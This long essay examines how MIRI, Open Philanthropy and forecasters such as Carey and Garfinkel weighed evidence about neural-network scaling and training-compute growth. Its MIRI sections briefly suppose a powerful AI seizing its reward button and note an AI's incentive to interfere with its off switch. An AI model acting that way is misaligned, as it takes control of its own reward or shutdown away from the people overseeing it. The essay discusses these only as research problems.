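Yudkowsky's published views on neural networks are much clearer for 2008 than for the years when the evidence for scaling was growing. Accounts of his later opinion often rely on a comment he supposedly made in a Facebook group sometime between 2014 and 2017. One reader remembers him saying that the success of deep learning (training networks with many layers) had shifted his view somewhat, but that he still didn't think neural networks were the royal road to AGI.

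Nobody has located the comment, and the recollection of it comes in two versions. In one, the reader recalls Yudkowsky saying that he leaned towards symbolic AI, in which programs apply explicit rules to explicit statements. In the other, the reader is less sure he said this. The preference would be odd, because Yudkowsky had ridiculed the whole contest between the logical and connectionist camps. His doubts about deep learning are easier to believe because they agree with what he has said since, though those later statements are better evidence of the doubts than the recollection is.

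### Did the essays predict that neural networks would fail?

In the 2020s, readers reread the essays and argued about what Yudkowsky had predicted. His critics think he expected neural networks to fail. They cite the jokes about the thirty-year-old revolution and the voodoo doll, and his comment from the same period that he was "no fan of neurons". They ask whether anyone who anticipated the next fifteen years could have written these things.

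His defenders answer that he was making fun of bad arguments. He made the remark about neurons in reply to a commenter who used the name of the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and was defending *Perceptrons*, Minsky's book with Seymour Papert on the limits of early networks. Networks also weren't very impressive in 2007. A few had done well on a handful of tasks, but their great successes came four or five years later and required faster computers and better architectures. Just making a 2007 network wider would not have produced AGI.

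This is true but doesn't settle much, because everybody knew that the networks of 2007 had not produced AGI. The interesting question was whether research on them was promising, and Yudkowsky was discouraging about that. One of his defenders eventually agreed that the essays count against his judgement of which research would work, though not necessarily of which research would be safe.

Another suggestion is that Yudkowsky might have foreseen the success of neural networks but kept it to himself because he thought such systems would be hard to make safe. Critics reply that he could have published a hash of his prediction, which is a short string of characters computed from the text. Nobody can feasibly recover the text from the hash or find another text with the same hash. A forecaster adds some random characters to the prediction, so that nobody can discover it by guessing, and posts the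 hash. When the forecaster reveals the text years later, anyone can check that it matches. A hashed prediction would have proved Yudkowsky's foresight without helping anyone build a dangerous system, but none by him has come to light.

The two sides disagree about whether the absence of a hash should count against him. In principle it should, because if finding one would raise a reader's confidence in him, not finding one has to lower it. But the effect may be slight. Take a reader who thinks it equally likely that Yudkowsky foresaw the success of neural networks and that he didn't, and who thinks that a person with such foresight would have bothered to publish a hash one time in ten. After finding no hash, the probability that he foresaw it is

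(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.47

so it has fallen by only three percentage points. The essays themselves are stronger evidence. Someone who was secretly worried about neural networks could have avoided the subject, whereas Yudkowsky kept returning to it in order to pour scorn on other people's hopes.

The critics are probably right about what he expected in 2008, but this shows little about how he treated evidence for scaling, because hardly any existed then. The Bell Labs and Microsoft papers were out, and neither gave much reason to expect AGI from a neural network. It is much harder to defend keeping that view through 2017 and 2018 without publicly explaining why the new results didn't change it.

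### Garfinkel's review and the later admissions

Garfinkel's review covers other cases besides the debate with Hanson. In 2001 Yudkowsky apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. In 2005 he was still recruiting for the project, and wrote that a good enough theory of AI would let the project manage with fewer people, as long as they were brilliant. He took the idea that insight was the bottleneck literally enough to organise his institute around it.

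Garfinkel concludes that Yudkowsky tends to hold dramatic views with too much confidence, and that people should not defer to his estimates of AI risk more than to those of others who have thought about the subject for a long time. He judges that Hanson's side of the debate has held up better on computing power, because huge amounts of compute and data have been central to recent progress. He adds that Hanson did not foresee deep learning either, and had praised Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, which now looks like a dead end.

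Garfinkel calls the examples in his review cherry-picked, says he had not fully read some of the works he discusses, and puts the chance that he would want to correct something at about 50 per cent. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that cautious people look better only because they make few large claims. He would correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still give his general outlook considerable weight. Rohin Shah, then at DeepMind, replied that the exact probabilities matter when people decide what to fund. In this 2022 exchange, Ngo and Shah were arguing about how far to trust Yudkowsky, and neither defended the forecast that AGI would need little computing power.

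Yudkowsky has since conceded part of the point. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he recalled saying that stacking more layers of transformers (the type of network behind GPT-3) would not lead all the way to AGI. He said GPT-4 had gone further than he thought this approach could, and he agreed when Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong. In a TED talk the same year, he guessed that an AI smarter than humanity was "zero to two" breakthroughs away, each about as important as the transformer. He still thought an insight might be missing, but he now accepted that no new one might be needed.

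In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. They explain that companies grow AI systems by gradient descent instead of designing them piece by piece, so even the engineers can't tell why a system behaves as it does. Yudkowsky had already complained in 2008 that people hoped to build minds they did not understand. He now expects them to succeed and thinks the result will kill everyone.

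## A research method that assumed unlimited computing power

MIRI researchers began their work on agent foundations by asking which safety problems would remain if computing power were unlimited. Learning curves show what a network achieves with limited computing power, so they have little bearing on those problems, and even a researcher who doubted Yudkowsky's forecasts could have had no use for them.

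### Choosing problems by making the task easier

*MIRI's Approach*, a 2015 essay by Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explains how MIRI chose research problems. Nobody had a smarter-than-human machine to study, so Soares asked what researchers would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler", for instance if they had lots of computing power and wanted the machine to pursue only a very simple goal.

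MIRI then kept the problems that met three conditions: researchers could do productive mathematics on them straight away, other AI researchers were unlikely to solve them in the normal course of making machines more capable, and people could not safely leave them to a machine. Soares thought few readers would object to these conditions, but he expected more resistance to his claim that asking the opening question would turn up problems that matter for AI of any architecture.

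Unbounded analysis means working out what a program should do if computing power were unlimited, and its standard example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because a chess position, unlike a step in a calculation, does not determine what comes next. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every possible sequence of moves. No computer can finish that search, and no machine beat the world champion until 1997. But Shannon knew what a chess program had to compute. Without that knowledge, Poe could not have begun to write even a bad one. Soares thought that people who wanted to build a safe superintelligence in 2015 understood their problem about as little as Poe had understood computer chess.

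### A Jupiter-sized computer told to make diamond

Soares imagined a computer the size of Jupiter, with access to the internet and to robotic factories and laboratories, and asked how to program it to make the universe contain as much diamond as possible. He defined diamond as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The example assumes that nobody objects to what the computer takes apart to get the carbon.

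Brute force would work for some other tasks. Suppose an indestructible box shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. An algorithm can treat every possible computer program, up to some length, as a hypothesis about the box. It discards the hypotheses that contradict what the box has done so far and gives shorter ones more weight (typically 2^(−ℓ) for a program of ℓ bits). It then gives the answers that the remaining hypotheses predict will score best. There are about 2 × 10³⁰¹ programs of up to 1,000 bits, and Jupiter contains only around 10⁵⁴ atoms, so a real computer of that size could not run this either, and "Jupiter-sized" effectively means unlimited. The procedure is still complete, and the only obstacle to running it is the computing power it needs.

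The diamond machine has no box to score its answers, so it has to build a model of the world, predict what would happen under each plan, and rank the predicted futures by how much diamond they contain. Brute force can find accurate models, but each is an opaque program that predicts the machine's sensor readings, with no part labelled "carbon atom". If a supervisor instead presses a reward button whenever the machine does something useful, a powerful machine's best plan may be to seize the button. Even a model with labels could fail, because the machine might start with a model that represents matter as atoms and later discover quantum mechanics. It would then have to find diamond again in a model with quite different contents. Nobody knew how to write a program that would do this, however fast the computer.

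Soares therefore distinguished problems that are solvable in principle but not in practice from problems that aren't solvable even in principle. Vision and language were solvable in principle, since the box procedure covers them. He called deep learning a "very powerful and exciting tool" for solving such problems in practice, and noted that most AI researchers worked on them. MIRI worked on the problems that nobody could solve even in principle.

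*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) had already listed such problems, including the general form of the diamond problem, how an agent should reason about a world that contains it, and what probability to give a mathematical statement that one has not yet had time to prove or refute. Another problem was how an agent could trust a successor it designs to be smarter than itself. The agent can't simulate everything the successor would do, because then the successor would not be smarter. It might instead try to prove that the successor reasons soundly. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so an agent that relies on proof can't confirm the soundness of a successor that reasons as it does.

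### Why a learning curve could not change the next problem

MIRI didn't state what this method implies for scaling evidence, but the inference is short. Suppose the loss falls with training compute C towards a floor c:

L = a·C^(−b) + c

If compute is unlimited, the first term vanishes for any positive exponent b, so b doesn't affect the analysis, even though in practice it determines whether a good language model is affordable. MIRI had set aside the tasks that people could already solve in principle. Deep learning was a way to make those tasks practical, and a learning curve measures how fast it does that. The diamond problem would therefore have stayed on MIRI's list whatever slope Baidu had found in 2017.

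The condition about other researchers had a similar effect. If good scaling results drew more people into neural network research, MIRI would have had less reason to join them.

A mathematician at MIRI could thus accept every published scaling curve and continue with the same proof, without predicting that scaling would fail. Soares wrote that MIRI made no strong claims about how quickly superintelligence would come, and Soares and Fallenstein expected their results to help whether it came in ten years or a hundred. MIRI also chose its researchers for their ability in mathematics and computer science, "rather than forecasting expertise or political acumen". Soares thought humanity had a poor record of predicting technology far ahead but a reasonable record of developing theory decades before it was needed, as Turing and Church did for computers. MIRI also had good reason to specialise because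 its research team had three people.

But the method only meant that scaling evidence gave researchers no reason to reorder their list. It could not show that there was time to solve the problems, or that the solutions would apply to the machines people actually built. A theory that takes thirty years to develop is not much use if AGI arrives in ten. Evidence that AGI was closer than expected should therefore have mattered to whether anyone worked on agent foundations at all.

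In 2015, one reader of the essay suggested that unlimited computing power might make the problem harder. Soares answered that anyone who has too much can leave the excess unused. Another reader then argued that the assumption could still point researchers at the wrong problem, because it leads them to imagine a single true model made of particles and ask where the diamond has gone. A real machine could never have enough computing power to think that way. It would keep a rough model with carbon atoms in it, which takes less computation, and use a finer one only where the extra precision was useful enough. The task would then be to keep the models in agreement, and experiments with learning systems looked like a good way to study that. This objection seems serious, because part of the diamond problem may come from the method used to find it.

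In the same discussion, Soares imagined asking a programmer from the future how her AGI builds its model of the world. He strongly expected that she could show him the algorithm and walk him through it. He wondered whether his critic expected her to say instead that she didn't know, and that "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". That is a fair description of how OpenAI made GPT-3 five years later. Soares thought this answer unlikely because he believed that researchers were still missing tools as important as the mathematics of cause and effect. So the method was partly tied to the expectation that general intelligence would need new ideas, although it did not strictly require that expectation.

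### What should not be built and what will not be built

MIRI also had a safety reason to avoid neural networks. In his 2008 paper *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky argued that networks are opaque, so their users can't tell how they reach their decisions, and that the people who developed them weren't thinking about how to keep a very powerful AI friendly. In 2015 MIRI made the milder point that researchers were improving deep networks without a theory of why they worked so well, although many were trying to develop one or to build tools for looking inside. Soares accepted that trial and error had produced useful applications, but he did not think it would be enough for a machine smarter than its makers.

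His example was a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. One of the program's designs used the circuit board's tracks as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, without using any of the board's capacitors. If the experimenters had tested the program only on a simulated board, where tracks can't pick up radio waves, they would never have learned that it could produce such a design.

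The opacity objection is a reason not to build AGI out of neural networks, but it isn't evidence that people won't. Opacity makes scaling curves more important, since they help to show how soon other people could build dangerous AGI. Someone who mistakes the objection for a forecast might ignore the curves because the route they describe is a bad one.

At least in writing, MIRI's researchers distinguished between building a superintelligent system and aligning one. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that systems built from "poorly understood heuristics" might reach superintelligence without anyone fully understanding why, but they thought it unlikely that anyone could then align such a system with human interests.

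### The conversation of October 2013

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI before Soares, had gone further in October 2013, when he and Yudkowsky met three sceptics: Holden Karnofsky, later the head of Open Philanthropy, and the machine-learning researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. According to the published transcript (MIRI, 2014), Muehlhauser said that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". He compared MIRI's work to autopilot software, where engineers who need guarantees choose a different architecture from the one that takes the least effort.

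Amodei doubted that opaque parts made an AI dangerous. He asked Yudkowsky to suppose that Google, within ten or twenty years, used statistical learning of the neural-network kind to build a vision system about as good as the human visual cortex. He then asked whether Yudkowsky would put it inside a Friendly AI, meaning one with safe and beneficial goals. Yudkowsky was basically happy to, as long as people understood the learning algorithm and the system only formed beliefs about the world. He was much more nervous about learned rules for action, especially any that governed how the AI rewrote itself, because one mistake there could permanently change its goals. He thought that a safe design could include some opaque parts, but that nobody could add safety to a finished AI made of such parts.

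His objection to neural networks was therefore narrower than his jokes about them suggest. He also said he would be much more worried about present-day algorithms if someone ran them on "a moon-sized computer", so in 2013 he evidently believed that scale alone could make a familiar algorithm dangerous. An obvious next question was how large the computer would have to be, and learning curves were the closest thing to evidence on it.

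Steinhardt questioned whether mathematicians had the best skills for the job. He also thought that the more technical work people do on safety, the later in an AI's development they can add it. Yudkowsky disagreed, and doubted that statistical testing could give even 90 per cent confidence in a superintelligence, because the system would operate in conditions unlike any in the tests. This disagreement affects how much scaling evidence matters. If engineers can add safety late, it is useful to know which systems they are going to build and to study early versions. If safety has to be there from the start, a forecast that somebody will build AGI without it is mostly a forecast of disaster, and gives a theorist little guidance about what to do differently.

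### Open Philanthropy's review

Three years later Open Philanthropy examined MIRI's research in more detail than any funder had before. MIRI submitted five recent results, all on agent foundations. Four technical advisers (Steinhardt, Amodei, Paul Christiano and Chris Olah) reviewed the papers. The last three later did prominent work on large neural networks. Eight outside reviewers, seven professors and a graduate student, assessed four of the five results. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

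They were unimpressed, comparing the combined output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. They also judged that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks compared with other research they might fund, though they called this judgement particularly tentative. Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. It still gave $500,000, partly because so few people were working on the problem and because it might have misjudged MIRI's approach.

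The advisers strongly agreed that MIRI's research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) within twenty years. Their agreement shows that in 2016 the field's largest funder and some of its best-informed researchers had considered this possibility and had seen that the research was a poor fit for it, though it wasn't a prediction that this would happen.

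In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) conceded that practical advanced AI would "almost certainly not be logic-based". He wrote that MIRI used logic because it was the best available tool for studying reasoners that can't work out every consequence of what they know. One reviewer complained that an algorithm took far too long to run. Soares replied that existing ideal methods could not run on any computer, so an algorithm that ran in doubly exponential time was progress. Another reviewer preferred research on a popular learning method's known tendency to make systems overestimate how good their situation is. Soares thought this research was worthwhile but expected ordinary machine-learning researchers to do it anyway.

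He also thought he and the reviewers agreed that, by default, people wouldn't understand the first smarter-than-human systems. Compared with the reviewers, he thought it would be much harder to make such systems safe without that understanding, and easier to change which kind of AI came first by doing basic research. He had in mind a change as large as the field's move from expert systems, which follow hand-written rules, to deep learning.

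This last belief connects "should not be built" to a research programme, and scaling evidence bears on it directly. Researchers adopted deep learning because it worked better, so to win them away, a theory of reasoning would have to lead to systems that could compete. That gets harder as the returns from larger networks become more predictable. Companies could use Baidu's curves to estimate costs, and agent foundations offered nothing similar. A MIRI researcher who ignored the curves as irrelevant to the mathematics was overlooking evidence about whether the plan could work.

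In May 2016, MIRI had announced a second agenda alongside agent foundations, on how to make systems descended from current machine learning safe, and MIRI (2016) said that the grant would support both. In an email he sent before the reviews, Yudkowsky described how he expected theory to eventually become practical. Researchers would notice a problem, such as an AI's incentive to interfere with its off switch, solve it for unlimited computing power and, "much later", find a version that worked with whatever machine-learning techniques people were using by then. The plan depended on there being enough time for that last step.

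### Dewey's estimate and what followed

In 2017 Dewey, who by then led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, estimated a 20 per cent chance that agent foundations would significantly help people build safe advanced AI if it reached maturity and little other safety research was done. He lowered this to 10 per cent after taking other research into account. He was more hopeful about training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve, an idea he took largely from Christiano, who was planning for AGI built without fundamentally new ideas.

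Dewey had looked for a case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped somebody design or repair a real one, and had found none. Much of his remaining confidence rested on the possibility that advanced AI would look very different from the systems of 2017. The value of the research therefore depended on a forecast, whether or not the researchers made one. Suppose, for illustration, that agent foundations has a 5 per cent chance of helping if AGI grows out of current methods and a 35 per cent chance if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the two equally likely should put the overall chance at 20 per cent. If scaling results persuade them that current methods are 80 per cent likely to lead to AGI, it becomes

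0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.11

and the case for the research is about half as strong.

Soares replied that small mistakes early in a design can cause great trouble later. In the early 1970s the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programmers were still fixing the resulting security holes decades afterwards. He also noted that probability theory had been useful throughout machine learning, although nobody builds a perfect probabilistic reasoner. This is a decent argument that basic theory can help with neural networks, but it doesn't show that MIRI's theory would, and Dewey had found AI researchers unenthusiastic about it.

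Dewey wanted the work to continue. He thought that few others would fund it and that a 10 per cent chance was worth some money. Later that year Open Philanthropy (2017) renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years, although it still had reservations about the research. At $1.25 million a year, this was nearly as much as the grant it had declined to make in 2016.

Unbounded analysis continued after GPT-3. In August 2020, *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2020) discussed arguments of this kind, and the MIRI researcher Abram Demski recommended Yudkowsky's essay on the method as the standard reference. MIRI changed course that December, announcing in a strategy update that a line of research begun in 2017 had largely failed and that its leaders were looking for something more promising. But that research was a newer programme, which MIRI had mostly kept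 private under its 2018 non-disclosure policy, and work on agent foundations continued.

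## Why fast growth in training compute was read as a coming slowdown

MIRI's mathematicians could assume unlimited computing power, but AI forecasters in the safety community could not, and some of them followed its growth closely. When OpenAI published its measurement of the growth in training compute in May 2018, Ryan Carey and Ben Garfinkel, both research fellows at FHI, wrote analyses of what it implied. Carey calculated that growth this fast would soon become unaffordable. Garfinkel argued that the measurement was a reason to expect less from AI, since so much extra compute had produced only the progress already seen.

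### Forecasts that compared hardware with the brain

Before 2018, most forecasts that linked computing power to AI were about when hardware would cross a threshold, the processing power of the human brain, as Moravec's *Mind Children* had been. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, got his figure from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. By his estimate, the retina checks about a million points for edges and movement, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each check, so a computer doing the retina's job would have to run

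1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which brings the total to 10¹⁴. As before, he based his forecast for humanlike robots on cheap machines instead of supercomputers. He expected the robots in the 2020s, when a computer of that speed would cost around $1,000.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, compared several estimates of this kind with the hardware trend and made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. In a later paper, *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, he was fairly confident that hardware to match the brain was coming, citing Moore's law and IBM's plans for a supercomputer ten times as fast as Moravec's estimate for the brain.

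AI Impacts later collected the published estimates. They ranged from about 3 × 10¹³ operations per second, based on Moravec's method, to 10²⁵ for a simulation that includes the brain's chemistry. The median was 10¹⁸. If computers double in speed every two years, they take 77 years to get from the lowest estimate to the highest.

Even an exact threshold could not have replaced a learning curve. Moravec came closest to drawing one. He believed that AI programs improve about as fast as the hardware available to researchers, and he plotted the ratings of chess programs, which rose from about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997. Over the same period, the number of move sequences a program could examine grew ten-million-fold. Ratings therefore rose by about 270 points for each tenfold increase, although Moravec attributed some of the gain to good ideas. But he used chess mainly to check his threshold,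 by asking what fraction of a brain it takes to play like the world champion.

By 2012 some in the safety community had become wary of predicting AI progress from hardware trends. In a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion, Muehlhauser (2012) declined to assume that Moore's law would continue or that hardware trends determine software progress.

### Tenfold growth every year

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) replaced guesses about hardware in general with estimates of the compute used to train particular AI systems. Its central chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, covers 15 well-known results. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, was trained on two graphics cards for five or six days. OpenAI multiplied the cards' top speed by the training time and assumed that they achieved a third of that speed, which gave 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. Counting the operations directly gave 0.0054. The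 estimate for AlphaGo Zero, which came five years after AlexNet, was about 1,860 petaflop/s-days, more than 300,000 times as much.

The compute used in the largest experiments had doubled about every 3.5 months, a figure OpenAI later corrected to 3.4. Doubling every two years would have produced only a sevenfold increase over the same period. Better chips explained some of the difference, but most of it came from researchers paying to use more chips at once.

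OpenAI thought the growth could go on for several more years. Companies already owned far more chips for running finished models than for training new ones, and the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on computer hardware. OpenAI also wrote that in many areas more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance". This was the post's most important claim for scaling, but it included no data on it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that he expected the trend to last another five years on existing hardware, and argued on that basis that AGI might be near.

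The safety community almost certainly knew about all of this. Katja Grace of AI Impacts and Geoffrey Irving of OpenAI's safety team both helped with the post. AI Impacts reproduced the chart on its website, noting that it had not checked the calculations, and then published Carey's and Garfinkel's analyses as guest posts.

### Carey's calculation

In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) tried to estimate when the largest AI experiments would become too expensive to fund. He needed the cost of the largest experiment, how fast that cost was rising, and the most that anyone would pay.

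Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million. Its final training run would have cost $35 million at Google's public prices, but he assumed that Google's own costs were about a tenth of that, and then allowed for earlier experiments.

If compute doubles every 3.5 months, it grows tenfold in 0.97 years. The price of computation had fallen tenfold every 4 years over the long run, but recently only every 12 years or so. Carey combined the two trends and concluded that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

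For the most that anyone would pay, he looked at the US government, which spent about 1 per cent of national income on the Manhattan Project and half a per cent on NASA during the Apollo programme. One per cent in 2018 was about $200 billion, or 20,000 times the cost of AlphaGo Zero. Since log₁₀ 20,000 is 4.3, the cost had to rise tenfold 4.3 times:

4.3 × 1.13 ≈ 4.9 years

4.3 × 1.39 ≈ 6.0 years

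A private company would have to stop sooner than a government. Amazon and Google each spent around $20 billion a year on research and development. If a company could spend all of that on one experiment, the trend could last another 3.5 to 4.5 years. Specialised chips that made computation a thousand times cheaper would add three or four years to the estimate for either a company or a government. Carey's final range was therefore 3.5 to 10 years, from a company using ordinary chips to a government using specialised ones. For the trend to continue much longer, the whole economy would have to start growing about tenfold a year.

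Carey's formula mistakenly uses 0.97, the number of years compute takes to grow tenfold, in place of 1.03, the number of tenfold increases in a year. With the right figure, costs rise tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years, and the $200 billion experiment would come after 4.5 to 5.5 years instead of 5 to 6. The correction makes the trend slightly less affordable than he thought and doesn't change his conclusion.

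### The milestones the trend would pass first

The other half of Carey's post is much less reassuring to anyone who hoped for a long wait. He asked how much compute it would take to simulate a human brain for the first eighteen years of its life. If a program had that much compute, learned as efficiently as a brain, and had similar data and built-in knowledge, it should be able to learn what an eighteen-year-old can. At the median of the estimates that AI Impacts had collected, this takes

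10¹⁸ × 18 × 365 ≈ 6.6 × 10²¹ operations per second, for one day

or about 7 million petaflop/s-days. The trend would get there in under 3.5 years, just before it became too expensive for a private company. With Moravec's much lower figure, the same childhood takes only 200 petaflop/s-days, and AlphaGo Zero had already used nine times as much.

AI systems learn more slowly than people, so Carey also tried a comparison that assumed a longer training time. AlphaGo Zero played about 2.5 million games before it overtook the version that beat Lee Sedol. At an hour a game, that is 285 years of play. If the trend continued, training runs would have enough compute to simulate a brain for 285 years only 14 months after they had enough to simulate one for 18 years. Only his last milestone, rerunning the evolution of nervous systems, was out of reach by any estimate. It would require simulating 10²⁵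 neurons for a billion years, which was decades away even if spending rose rapidly.

Carey guessed that AGI would be easier than simulating evolution, and could come either before or after the 285-year milestone. As a rougher test, he suggested that AGI is probably more than six years away if it looks further from AlphaGo Zero than AlphaGo Zero was from AlexNet. He also thought a few more years of the trend might supply enough compute for AGI, a view that is lost if only his section on costs is quoted.

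### Garfinkel's argument about returns

Garfinkel argued more pessimistically that people who had underestimated the growth of compute must have overestimated how much each increase had improved AI. They knew roughly how much AI had improved since 2012, and now learned that the improvement had taken far more compute than they had thought.

This correction could be large. By OpenAI's figures, compute had grown 300,000 times, or 5.5 tenfold steps. Someone who assumed a two-year doubling would have thought it had grown sevenfold, or 0.85 of a step. If compute was the main cause of the progress, each step had contributed less than a sixth as much as this person believed. The steps were also about to become much rarer. Each had been taking about a year, but once budgets stopped rising, compute would grow only as fast as computation got cheaper, and by Carey's figures a tenfold increase would then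 take 4 to 12 years. Garfinkel thought that, unless something important changed, people should expect progress to slow down fairly soon, and should expect to be disappointed by how far AI had got by then.

He thought this was the normal way to read such data. When spending on drug research rises exponentially and the number of new drugs stays about the same, the industry worries. He thought anyone who wanted to treat AI differently should give the rest of the field a good reason.

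In a footnote, Garfinkel described an argument that would make the OpenAI data good news for anyone hoping for AGI. It depends on three claims: that somebody could estimate the minimum compute needed to match a human brain without relying on how fast AI was progressing, that this amount would become available before budgets ran out, and that having it would be nearly enough to train systems that do much of what people can do. If all three held, that compute threshold might be five years away instead of ten, and low returns before it would hardly matter. But Garfinkel doubted that anyone could make all three claims convincing at once.

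Carey's median estimate happened to meet the first two conditions, though only just. The third, that enough compute is nearly sufficient, is close to the scaling hypothesis itself. Both analyses therefore depended on a question that could not be settled from the compute trend or the size of the brain, but on which learning curves offered at least some evidence. The Baidu team had published learning curves the year before that directly measured the returns Garfinkel was trying to infer. Neither he nor Carey mentioned them. This was a missed opportunity, although the curves were for data rather than compute, and the one for language would probably have strengthened Garfinkel's case.

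In 2019 forum readers disagreed about what the growth in compute implied. One proposed treating capability as compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If people had judged capability correctly but underestimated compute, the algorithms had to be worse than they thought. But this reader doubted that anyone could judge capability so precisely, and added that the largest systems had only just reached a blackbird's neuron count, so the most impressive results might still be to come. Another reader trusted his sense of how fast the field was moving more than any count of operations. He conceded Garfinkel's point that people like him should now expect AGI later than they had before if they had formed that sense without knowing how quickly compute was growing.

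### The trend had already stopped

AlphaGo Zero appeared in October 2017 and GPT-3 in May 2020, 31 months later. If OpenAI's trend had continued, the training compute of the largest experiment would have grown about 460-fold in that time, to about 860,000 petaflop/s-days, but GPT-3 used 3,640. At Carey's rates, the cost of the largest experiment would have risen from $10 million in 2018 to between $220 million and $450 million, but a later estimate put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $4.6 million.

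In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven newer systems to OpenAI's data and argued that the growth had stalled at about the time OpenAI announced it. By his estimate, GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. So Carey was right that the trend couldn't last, and if anything his dates for its end were too late, though he had presented them as upper limits.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, then collected data on 123 systems from seven decades. Training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010, and about every 6 months for most systems from 2010. The largest models, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015, formed a separate group whose training compute started about a hundred times higher and doubled every 10 months. OpenAI had fitted a single trend line to both groups, and the jump between them made that line steeper.

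OpenAI's measurement of past growth was sound. When Sevilla and colleagues treated the systems from AlexNet to AlphaZero (a program of late 2017 that also learned chess) as a single group, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's. They were unsure about their own division of systems into groups, which they had first made by eye and then justified with a statistical threshold. The extrapolation from past growth failed, yet a 2022 study by Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser, which Sevilla and colleagues cite, was still projecting costs from a doubling time of 3.4 months.

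The research institute Epoch AI, which grew out of this work, redid the analysis in 2024 with three times as much data. It compared models that were among the ten largest when they appeared, leaving out AlphaGo Zero and the related program AlphaGo Master, which had used most of their compute to simulate games. Compute for the remaining models grew about 4.2-fold a year after 2018. With the two Go programs included, growth looks faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. Epoch suggested, without much confidence, that developers in the early 2010s had been using far less compute than they had available, so they could expand quickly until they needed large, purpose-built clusters.

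Language models had even more room to grow. In an appendix to the 2018 post, OpenAI listed important results that had needed only modest compute, including the original transformer, at 0.089 petaflop/s-days. GPT-3, a transformer built three years later, used 41,000 times as much, while the record for compute used in a single AI experiment had only doubled. A budget limit calculated from the most expensive experiment was therefore a very poor guide to how far a promising kind of model could grow when it still used little compute.

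### Slower growth, better returns

At the corrected growth rates, the largest experiments stay affordable for much longer. The table starts from Carey's $10 million and assumes chips deliver 49 per cent more performance per dollar each year, a recent figure from Epoch that falls within the range Carey used.

| Growth in compute per year | Growth over five years | Cost of the largest experiment after five years |
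|---|---|---|
| 10.8-fold (OpenAI's trend) | 147,000-fold | $200 billion |
| 5-fold | 3,100-fold | $4.3 billion |
| 4-fold | 1,000-fold | $1.4 billion |

Only a government could pay the first of these sums, and only if it treated AI like the Manhattan Project. Several companies could afford the others. If compute doubles every six months, Carey's own method implies that the trend could continue for 8 to 12 years before an experiment costs $200 billion, even without gains from specialised chips.

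On a logarithmic scale, fourfold annual growth is about 60 per cent as fast as 10.8-fold growth, so someone who believed that recent progress had depended on a tenfold increase every year should have expected AI to advance at little more than half its former pace. But GPT-3, with twice the training compute of a Go program, could do things that surprised nearly everyone, and GPT-4 followed in 2023 with about one three-thousandth of the compute that OpenAI's old trend line projected. Each tenfold increase evidently produced more progress than Garfinkel's argument implied. Epoch AI attributes only about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the preceding decade to larger scale, and the rest must have come from elsewhere, such as better algorithms.

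Garfinkel had expected growth in compute to slow and progress to slow with it. Compute growth did slow, but progress did not. However, he was mainly warning people not to treat the OpenAI data as strong evidence that AGI was near, and he was right on that narrower point.

One forum commenter later recalled hearing a cruder version of the argument from at least a few people between 2018 and 2021. If compute doubled every 3.4 months, they reasoned, training runs would cost around a trillion dollars by 2025, so unless AGI arrived before then, an "AI winter" (a collapse of interest and funding) would follow. The dates agree with Carey's calculation, in which the cost reaches a trillion dollars about a year after it reaches $200 billion. But the argument leaves out the possibility that compute would grow more slowly and that this would be enough. The commenter thought the public evidence of the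 time had been consistent with long timelines, and added that the scaling laws OpenAI published in 2020 had also made the returns look worse than they were. When somebody objected that the people who predicted short timelines had still been right, the commenter agreed that they deserved credit and that nobody should get credit for being wrong for understandable reasons.

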